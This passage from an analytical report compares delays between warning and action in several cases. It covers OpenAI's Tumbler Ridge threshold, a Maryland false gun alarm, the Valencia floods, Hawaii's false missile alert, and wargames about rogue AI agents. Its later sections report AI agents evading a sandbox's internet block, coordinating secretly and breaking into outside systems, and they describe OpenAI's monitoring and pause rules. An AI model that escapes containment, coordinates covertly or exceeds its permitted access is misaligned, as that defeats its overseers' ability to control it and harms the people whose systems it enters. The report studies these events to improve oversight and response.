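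Privacy rules gave OpenAI some discretion. Tom's Hardware notes that the company's policy for users outside the United States and the EU allowed but did not require it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. Canada's federal privacy law has an exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. A cautious lawyer might read "emergency" to mean an imminent threat, so the exception may lead companies to adopt a threshold like OpenAI's.

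The law requires some professionals to act. A California court ruled in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court made that duty for a professional with a few dozen patients, and it is harder to apply to a company when millions of people it has never assessed talk to its software.

### What OpenAI changed

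O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under its revised rules if it discovered the account today. A user can now meet the criteria without mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack in a conversation, and mental-health and behavioural experts help assess hard cases. She also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

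According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), trained staff review each automatic flag in context and pass the more serious cases to deeper investigation. The company still notifies police when there is an "imminent and credible risk", so the main change is in what evidence can meet that test. The effect of that change depends on how reviewers interpret "imminent", which outsiders can't observe.

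In her letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dates the work with experts on the new criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of it preceded the shooting. If OpenAI had reapplied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have referred this one in time. Solomon later asked for such a review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

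The ban also had a drawback. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed, and the company found it only after her name became public. The ban ended her misuse of the first account but did not contain the danger, and it may have left OpenAI knowing less about her than before.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). British Columbia sued the company in September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy.

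A report from OpenAI to police could have made a difference, but it is much less certain that it would have. Police had already visited the user's home several times over mental-health concerns, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The report might have changed how they saw those visits, or it might only have been added to a file that already worried them.

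Outsiders cannot judge how alarming the messages were. OpenAI gave police information about the account after the shooting but refused to show the messages to provincial officials, according to Narcity. paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that by the end of October the company was also challenging the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents.

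### Armed police after a cancelled alarm

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, software that Baltimore County's school system uses to search camera images for guns, flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland. The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a bag of crisps. Reviewers rejected the false alarm within two minutes, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), but armed police still came.

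| Time | Minutes since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19:04 | – | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 19:05–19:06 | 1–2 | Two school safety managers and a police liaison officer review the image and cancel the alert |
| 19:17 | 13 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 19:23 | 19 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

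Allen said officers from about eight cars pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. ABC 17 News reports that he told a local station he had wondered whether he was about to die.

Central safety staff decide whether an alert is real, and school administrators, including the principal, receive the messages only for awareness. But her message contained a picture of a possible gun at her school, which few people would treat as just information. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education found she had opened the link in a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could hide the later text that cancelled the alert. She tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the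 grounds.

Her response was also too slow for a real gun. Police arrived 19 minutes after the first alert, by which time a gunman could have killed many people. The school system suffered the consequences of a false alarm without showing that it could respond quickly to a real threat. If the reviewers had confirmed the alert at 19:06, they would have called the police themselves, so police would probably have responded faster to a real gun.

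The inspector general reported that 15 people received the notification, 10 of them in the police department. Each extra recipient might notice a danger that the reviewers missed, but might also act on an alarm that the reviewers have already cancelled. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app so that everyone sees the same format, and training staff twice a year. The app could help by showing the cancellation beside the original picture. Training alone is a weaker remedy, because a frightened person looking at an enlarged picture may still miss a text message.

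According to WMAR, the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved. Officers sent to a report of a weapon can't assume that a late cancellation is correct, because the school might have cancelled the wrong alert. They can still use it to approach more cautiously, but only if it reaches them before they arrive.

The school system has received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, so the principal would have had good reason to expect a false alarm. Like the participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments who kept checking doubtful alarms, she checked this one, but her way of checking led to an armed response.

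### Eighty-eight minutes in Valencia

Floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024. The regional government sent a warning to every mobile phone in the area at 20:11, when water had already filled streets, garages and ground-floor homes. Most of what is known about the delay comes from a criminal investigation led by a judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns.

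| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soon after 07:30 | Spain's weather service raises its warning for part of the province to red, the highest level |
| About 12:20 | The regional emergency centre issues an alert for the Poyo ravine, which runs through several of the towns later flooded |
| 17:00 | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 18:43 | The river-basin authority emails that 1,686 cubic metres of water a second are flowing down the ravine |
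| 18:55 | A gauge records 2,282 cubic metres a second, and then the flood destroys it |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends the alert to phones |

The regional government blames the basin authority, which sent no email warning about the Poyo between 16:13 and 18:43, when the flow rose enormously. The central government, which oversees the authority, answers that the readings were online the whole time. This dispute is about who should have noticed the rise before 18:43, so it cannot explain the 88-minute delay after the 18:43 email, when the committee was already in session.

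The committee seems to have waited partly because it was worried about another danger, much as operators who are busy with one fault can put off a more serious one. Forata, a dam on a different river, was close to overflowing, and its failure would have been catastrophic. Witnesses have told the judge that officials discussed a mobile alert well before they sent one and spent some of that time on its wording. The officials might instead have sent a short warning about the ravine first and settled the message about the dam later.

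Authority was also less clear in practice than it was formally. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, headed the committee, and the judge has held that the alert was the regional government's responsibility. Soon after the flood, Pradas said she had not known the phone alert existed until the evening of the flood, though she later withdrew the remark. Messages she gave the court show the regional president's chief of staff urging her not to confine the population. The president, Carlos Mazón, reached the emergency centre after the alert had gone out.

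The region might have lacked the powers to order people to stay indoors, but it needed no such powers to advise them to move upstairs. The alert that finally went out told people to avoid travelling in the province but did not tell them to move upstairs. The judge said the alert was late and its content was wrong. She made these findings during a criminal investigation, before any trial.

Other institutions acted earlier on much the same forecast. The University of Valencia had cancelled classes the day before, and the provincial council sent its staff home in the early afternoon. A false alarm would have meant a lost day of work for them, but a message to every phone in the province would have been far more conspicuous. In September 2023, Madrid's regional government sent such a message, asking people to stay at home during a storm. The worst of the rain missed the capital and many residents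 complained, although the storm killed people elsewhere in the region. The Madrid case shows that a sound precaution can look foolish to the people it was meant to protect, though there is no evidence that officials in Valencia had it in mind.

### Thirty-eight minutes to correct an alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told everyone in the state by phone, radio and television that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Both the state and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone networks, investigated the error.

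| Time | Minutes since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 08:05 | – | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill at the change of shift, posing as an officer from the US military's Pacific Command |
| 08:07 | 0 | A warning officer sends the public alert |
| 08:09 | 2 | The agency tells the governor, David Ige, that the alert is false |
| 08:12 | 5 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops new transmissions but sends nothing to phones that already have it |
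| 08:20 | 13 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 08:24 | 17 | Ige repeats the correction on Twitter |
| About 08:30 | 23 | The agency phones the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) about sending a correction to phones |
| 08:45 | 38 | The correction reaches phones |

The supervisor's recorded message included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". The warning officer said he believed the attack was real. His colleagues understood that it was an exercise, but the software let one person alert the whole state without anyone else's agreement.

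The agency identified the cause almost immediately, because the people who had started the drill were in the same building. Nearly all the delay came afterwards, because the only message it had prepared was for a missile. The FCC found that the agency had no plan for correcting a false alert, so staff had to decide which kind of message to use, consult FEMA and write the text. FEMA later said that the state had not needed its approval. The call to FEMA was short, but staff made it more than 20 minutes after the alert, while frightened people were still in shelters and storm drains.

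Governor Ige learned within two minutes that Hawaii's missile alert was false, but the correction took 38 minutes to reach residents' phones. He later admitted that he had not known the log-in for his Twitter account. Residents waited longer for the correction than the roughly 20 minutes a missile from North Korea would take to reach Hawaii.

Hawaii afterwards prepared a correction message for future false alerts and required two people to approve both tests and real alerts. The prepared message has almost no drawback. The second approval makes a false alert less likely, but it could also delay a real one if the second person is away or wants to discuss it, and there would be at most 20 minutes of warning. The state can limit that risk by always having two people on duty who are authorized to approve alerts.

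### Where the time went

The four delays occurred at different points after the warning had reached someone who could act.

| Case | Warning or correction was available by | What came late | Delay | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | A report to the police | 225 to 254 days, until the shooting | A threshold that the case did not meet |
| Kenwood | 19:06 | News of the cancellation to the principal and the officers sent to the school | At least 17 minutes | A message that the principal did not see |
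| Valencia | 18:43 | A warning to the public | 88 minutes | Competing dangers, wording and doubts about powers |
| Hawaii | 08:09 | A correction to phones | 36 minutes | No prepared message, and doubt about who had to agree |

In Valencia and Hawaii, officials with the legal power to send a message behaved as if they needed more authority than they had. A written rule that names the person in charge may therefore do little if that person has never used the power or doesn't know its limits. At Kenwood, the principal had no formal authority over the alert but could bring armed officers to the school with one call. The better fix there is to make sure that whoever receives an alarm also sees its cancellation. Taking away the principal's ability to call the police would be dangerous, because anyone who sees a gun should be able to do so.

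Cancelling an alarm is a separate task that must be done quickly and through its own channel. Hawaii's alert interrupted everyone, but the social-media posts cancelling it reached only people who happened to look there. At Kenwood, the cancellation went to the principal's phone, but as a second text that was much easier to miss than the picture of a possible weapon. In both cases, staff had ended the alarm on their own system long before the people affected knew it was over.

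Tumbler Ridge is the strongest reason to question a threshold, but deciding where the threshold should be would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed in the same months and how many of those users became violent. OpenAI's decision not to refer such users would be easier to defend if one in 2,000 of them killed someone than if one in five did. For Kenwood, there is at least a rough count of alerts, but no count of how often police responded to an unneeded one.

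The evidence that earlier action would have helped is much stronger for Valencia than for Tumbler Ridge. People in garages and ground-floor rooms in Valencia needed only a few minutes to climb the stairs, so a clear message at 18:43 would very probably have saved some of them. In Tumbler Ridge, a report would have helped only if it had persuaded the police to intervene and the intervention had kept working for months.

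The blame OpenAI faced also changed once the harm was visible. In June 2025, it risked complaints about police visiting a teenager's home, but by September 2026 it faced a lawsuit from British Columbia and 37 others in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. A company in that position may start referring far too many people to the police, because a needless visit now does it less damage than a missed threat. Researchers can observe such shifts in real cases only after someone has been hurt, but in simulated crises they can give many groups the same warning and record how long each one waits.

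## What do crisis exercises show about governments facing an emergency caused by AI?

In spring 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began running a simulated emergency in which AI agents attack the United States and nobody knows at first that the agents are responsible. Four groups went through the same scenario over two months. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed, so they also looked for steps they could take before they knew who was responsible.

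The participants played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials agree on advice to the US president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each session lasted two hours, needed no preparation and had two turns. In each turn, an expert briefed the group, which then discussed what to recommend.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
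|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

RAND counted 17 of the 50 participants as current or former officials, 11 of them in the last group. The third group had one official and nine junior analysts, so its views are weaker evidence of what a real committee would do.

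### Twenty-six deaths and no known attacker

In the first turn of the exercise, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening in other countries, and the intelligence agencies can't say who is behind them.

Participants considered China, terrorists, an AI agent outside anyone's control, and other possible sources. Smith and colleagues do not report how many people favoured each one, so the exercise can't show whether officials think first of the cause they know best, as plant operators do.

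If China was behind the attack, participants regarded it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was behind it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

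Participants identified some "no-regret" responses, which made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, contain the attack by isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and draw up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

All four groups also wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or how to get the companies that built and ran them to switch them off at short notice. Even with the authority to order a shutdown, the president's advisers might have no way to carry it out, unlike the engineer at the invented water utility, who could disconnect the program in ten minutes but lacked the authority.

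### What changed when the culprit was an AI

The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All the groups now sought to attack the agents themselves. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. They also considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for such a crisis. But they still wanted ways to deter China and others from taking advantage of the emergency.

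Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible at this stage because the agents had spread so far. If they were right, the week spent looking for a culprit did more damage than any wrong choice after it. For example, if the number of infected systems had doubled every day, it would have grown 128-fold by the second meeting. This makes the no-regret measures look more valuable than they may have seemed in the first turn, when they were the options left after the group failed to agree on a suspect.

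The groups lacked a quick way to examine an AI model, find out who owned it and tell an accident from an intentional attack. Participants noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. They also wanted backups for critical infrastructure. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks it needed to coordinate a response.

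Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and could not agree. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

### Why governments need to know who did it

An engineer who stops an overheating pump protects it, whatever the cause. A government can also contain damage without knowing the cause, but its strongest measures are aimed at someone, and they do harm if it picks the wrong target.

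| Cause | Who can stop it | Suitable response | Risk if the government wrongly assumes this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state | That state's leaders | Sanctions, threats or force | It attacks a country that did nothing |
| A criminal group | Police, with help from the countries where the group operates | Arrests and seizure of servers | A state attacker goes undeterred |
| A developer's accident | The developer | A call to the company, and an order to halt its agents | A real attacker keeps working while officials wait for the company |
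| An uncontrolled AI system | Perhaps nobody, though network owners can limit its spread | Isolation of machines in many countries at once | It reveals weak points in its networks to the state attacking them |

Other exercises suggest that doubt about the attacker slows governments down. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran wargames about a massive cyberattack on American territory, and its *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity* describes the likely confusion as disastrous. A report that seems to come from the same series, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), describes a game about Russia in which one private security firm was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, while another blamed politically motivated hackers. The less certain players were that a government was involved, the slower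 and more tentative their responses became.

RAND's participants were also uncertain whether more attacks were coming, and that made them favour more aggressive responses. Officials at the same meeting can therefore be reluctant to strike because they don't know who attacked, yet want to strike because they don't know whether another attack is coming. Neither set of games shows which uncertainty would have more influence on their decision.

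A survey experiment, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), measured the effect of doubt more directly. It asked 2,025 members of the American public, not officials, about economic, diplomatic and military responses to cyberattacks, and varied how certain it was who had carried them out. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the researchers put the threshold for support at about 60 per cent certainty, though it varied with the suspect. Respondents gave the benefit of the doubt less often to rival countries than to allies.

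If such estimates are accurate, a government that retaliates at 60 per cent certainty punishes the wrong country two times in five. By the rule described earlier, retaliating is worthwhile only if leaving a guilty state unpunished does at least two-thirds as much harm as punishing an innocent one. That may be true when the response is a diplomatic protest, but it is very hard to believe when the response is a military strike on a country with nuclear weapons.

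After an accident with an AI agent, a government's sincere denial would also be a problem, because it would sound just like a false one. Sukin and Hedgecock, who study how states respond to covert attacks, argue that victims are more likely to retaliate, but do so more mildly, when the attacker can deny responsibility. They distinguish denial from doubt, because a victim may know who attacked it even when the attacker denies it.

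Accidents could also make it easier for hostile states to attack without being blamed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender that receives an imperfect signal of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others have less to fear from attacking.

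Stray AI agents might have a similar effect, even though nobody can deter them. Suppose a hostile state causes a certain kind of intrusion nine times a year and stray agents cause it once. A victim who knows only these rates is 90 per cent sure that the state caused a new intrusion. If stray agents start causing nine a year too, the victim's confidence falls to 50 per cent, below the public's threshold for retaliation, although the state has not changed its behaviour.

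### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, nearly three years after their leaders first took up the idea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the leaders authorised talks after meeting in Woodside, California, in 2023. At the talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

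The United States and China each published a version of their September agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version uses "AI incidents" but is otherwise nearly identical. Both also provide for a wider dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

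Neither article explains how the US-China channel for reporting AI incidents will work. Fakti's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* notes that the announcement did not specify the channel's form, the institutions involved or any procedures. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in remarks released on 11 November, described the channel as still under development. He said it would give prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models, but gave no start date.

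Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a firm promise about military decisions would not establish whom an official on a night shift should phone about a stray AI agent.

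The US and China will have to decide what counts as an incident, and experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

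Triolo also says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. This may be the greater obstacle, because nobody could have used a hotline to warn of the Medicare breach until OpenAI found it in its own records.

A timely message must also be believable. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how the US or China would assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack could also phone and claim it was an accident, so the call alone proves little. A call made before the victim had noticed the intrusion would be stronger evidence, since a deliberate attacker has little reason to reveal an intrusion that is still working.

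The developer's logs and a list of every machine the agent had reached would also help, but sharing them would reveal a good deal about the model's capabilities to the country's main competitor. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects such information.

### Hesitation when the cause is known

Attribution is one cause of delay in these exercises, but senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France also spent time debating instead of responding when they played out an AI crisis whose cause they knew. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme, which was developed jointly by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

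In each of the three sessions, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. The ministers' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost whatever influence over the problem it had gained through its links with FlowGPT's developer.

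The officials argued about when a series of AI-assisted attacks stops being a routine matter for specialists and becomes a national crisis. No single event settled the question the way the deaths in Los Angeles did. They also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on its developer, which might be biased. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries.

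The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI developer. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and then a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Teams played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's.

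One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. The institute's account is useful evidence that participants felt unprepared, but it doesn't record what the teams decided or how long they took, so it can't show which part of the response would have failed.

### How much can a two-hour game show?

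*When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, supports using wargames because real crises rarely show what would have happened if leaders had acted differently. If one country threatens another to deter an attack and none follows, the threat may have worked, or the other country may never have planned to attack. In a wargame, researchers can give many groups the same crisis and compare how they respond.

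RAND's four groups are too few for much comparison. Its 50 participants cannot be treated as 50 independent opinions, because one confident speaker can sway a whole room. If all four groups wanted something, such as the ability to shut down particular machines, the share of similar groups that want it could still be as low as 47 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That figure assumes random selection, but RAND chose people largely for their work on AI or national security. RAND also changed the story slightly between runs, so a difference between two groups might come from the script.

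The designers' choices shaped some of the findings too. RAND's team withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, and participants then said they urgently needed to identify attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote a fast-moving, ambiguous scenario and concluded that present methods may not cope with speed and ambiguity. These findings may well be right, but the exercises could hardly have produced the opposite. RAND may let future groups analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing their decisions with those of groups left in doubt would be a much better test of how much attribution matters.

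None of the exercises can show how long a real government would take. A two-hour session covered a week of the scenario, and every participant was already in the room, briefed by an expert and given options prepared by staff. A short session leaves little room for the competing dangers and arguments over wording that delayed officials in Valencia. Mistakes also have no real consequences. A participant who recommends shutting down the power grid will not lose electricity or face an inquiry. This probably makes people bolder than they would be in office, though some may be more cautious in front of colleagues.

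These weaknesses affect the lists of missing capabilities least. If the government has no inventory of vulnerable machines, a single group can notice that it is missing, and anyone can check afterwards whether the group was right.

### The exercises and the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents that had broken into its systems without knowing whose they were, which supports the idea of acting before identifying who is responsible. But the team was closing access to its own servers. A government that isolates a data centre interrupts other people's work, so it may hesitate longer.

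RAND's exercise allowed one week between the attack and its attribution to AI agents. The link between OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion emerged after nine days, which is fairly close, but outsiders took about three months to connect OpenAI's agents with the Medicare breach and the German wiki. A week looks optimistic for incidents that don't kill anyone or disrupt a service.

Participants in both RAND programmes expected governments to depend on private companies for information. This happened in the Medicare breach, which Australia learned of only from OpenAI. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, so the European officials' argument over what counts as a crisis was more realistic than the American exercise, in which the most senior US officials had already met. However, 26 deaths would have brought Australian ministers together sooner.

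Unlike the agents in the second turn of RAND's exercise, the real agents had an owner that could shut them down. The quickest remedy was to find the right company and get it to act, which RAND's scenario did not allow. Participants in the exercise did ask for ways to identify an agent's owner and to tell an accident from an attack. In 2026, those would have helped more than a means of counterattack.

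RAND's participants worried most about blaming the wrong country, a danger no incident has yet tested. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into several American government websites. Because OpenAI is an American company, officials in Washington could ask it directly what had happened. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese developer, the officials would have had to ask Beijing and then decide whether to believe the answer.

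## How can an organisation shorten the time from alarm to action?

Participants in the crisis exercises were already in the room, with an expert briefing them, when they had to decide. A real organisation first has to get someone to look at the alarm, and then give that person a way to act on it. Refineries, hospitals and stock exchanges have used some measures for doing this for decades, but those designed for AI agents are only a few months old.

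### Fewer alarms, with a rank for each

Two industrial standards limit how many alarms one operator should receive. The British guide is publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), and the American standard is ISA-18.2.

| Condition | Standard | Acceptable | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | ISA-18.2 | About 6 an hour | More than about 12 an hour |
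| First ten minutes after a major upset | EEMUA 191 | Fewer than 10 | 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, and over 100 is excessive |

ISA-18.2 also suggests ranking about 80 per cent of alarms as low priority, 15 per cent as medium and 5 per cent as high. An operator with 150 alarms a day would then get seven or eight high-priority ones. Two operators at Milford Haven received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

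To get below these limits, a team reviews each alarm, asks what the operator should do about it, and removes it if it needs no response. Whalen and colleagues (2014) did something similar on a heart ward at Boston Medical Center and cut audible alarms by 89 per cent. They reported no harm to patients from the change, but one ward provides limited evidence about whether a missing alarm would matter in a rare emergency.

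The limits are based more on surveys and industrial experience than on controlled experiments. They are meant to prevent overload and don't measure whether alarms are true. The invented water utility's monitoring software would easily meet them because it gave a false alarm only about every four days, even though fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms were true. The reviewer who had to approve an AI agent's commands, however, received 200 requests in an eight-hour day. That is one every 2.4 minutes, about twice the maximum manageable rate under ISA-18.2.

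### Joining weak signals into one alarm

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score to combine weak signs of illness. A nurse gives a patient up to three points for each of six measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate, and adds two if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of five triggers an urgent review, and seven triggers an emergency response. A score of three on any single measurement also triggers a review, because a low total could otherwise hide one very abnormal sign.

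A similar score could have helped OpenAI's responders. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 hacking test in 1,000 has escaped its isolation. A port sweep is common in such tests and only doubles the odds of an escape. Messages between supposedly isolated agents multiply the odds by 20, and an unexplained administrator account multiplies them by 50. The probability of an escape is about 0.2 per cent given the port sweep alone, 2 per cent given the messages alone and 5 per cent given the account alone. Given all three, it is 67 per cent, or somewhat less if one harmless cause tends to produce them all. Nobody sees that combined figure if the findings go to three different teams.

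Software that combines signals also has to give the result enough priority, which Hugging Face's system failed to do in July, and people have to respond well to it. In the MERIT trial (2005), 12 of 23 Australian hospitals introduced an emergency team that any member of staff could call when a patient's measurements crossed set limits. Staff in these hospitals called for emergency help almost three times as often as staff in the others, but cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths did not fall significantly, possibly because staff still did not call for many of the patients who met the criteria.

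### Reaching someone at any hour

Round-the-clock paging is an obvious remedy, since OpenAI's alarms in June and July all came at weekends and Hugging Face's intruders were active for most of a weekend. A page is a message that interrupts the on-call responder wherever she is. If she doesn't answer, the system pages someone else.

An on-call rota needs many staff. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends at least eight engineers for a rota at a single site, and no more than two incidents in a twelve-hour shift, because each takes about six hours to deal with properly. A small water utility may not have eight engineers, but it could share a rota with neighbouring utilities if whoever answers is authorised to act on any member's equipment.

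Alerting someone quickly does not guarantee that they will stop the problem quickly. On Sunday 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got round a block on internet access and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack, a workplace chat program, within three minutes. The run then continued for about two and a half hours.

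### One owner, with authority to stop

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised a single procedure for incidents involving both security and model behaviour. It plans to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and to decide who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Such a list would have required the team that saw the message board in May to report it, even if they thought it was only cheating.

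A joint team could cause delay if everyone waits for it to assemble. American emergency services avoid this with the Incident Command System, in which the first qualified responder to arrive takes charge until someone relieves them. An on-call security engineer could likewise take charge of an AI incident at once, stop the agent, and later hand over to a specialist in model behaviour.

That engineer needs to be given the authority to stop operations before an emergency occurs. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, the manager of a connected platform, Claymore, kept producing oil while he sought approval to stop from company staff on shore. The fire killed 167 people. Oil and gas from the connected platforms fed the fire, though earlier action by those platforms would not have prevented the first explosion.

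An organisation can easily give staff written authority to stop an operation, but they often don't use it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation (2017) found that crews did so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings ended safely, which probably taught the crews that they could ignore the rule. An organisation should therefore review the occasions when staff could have stopped and didn't, as well as those when they did. If it reviews only the stops, staff will learn that stopping leads to an inquiry.

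### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI first published its new time limits on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine the model's written reasoning and actions, and the rest of the procedure depends on people.

- OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
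- A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
- If those teams cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and evaluations when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more powerful Astra models, it also covers all other tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing required for the work it covers. The company has not disclosed what share of its total computing that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

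The two half-hours add up, so an agent could run for an hour after the system detects it, plus the time detection takes. That would still have been much faster than the response on 19 July. The rule would have required a pause more than an hour and a half before OpenAI's agents obtained the company's stored secrets, and about four and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs.

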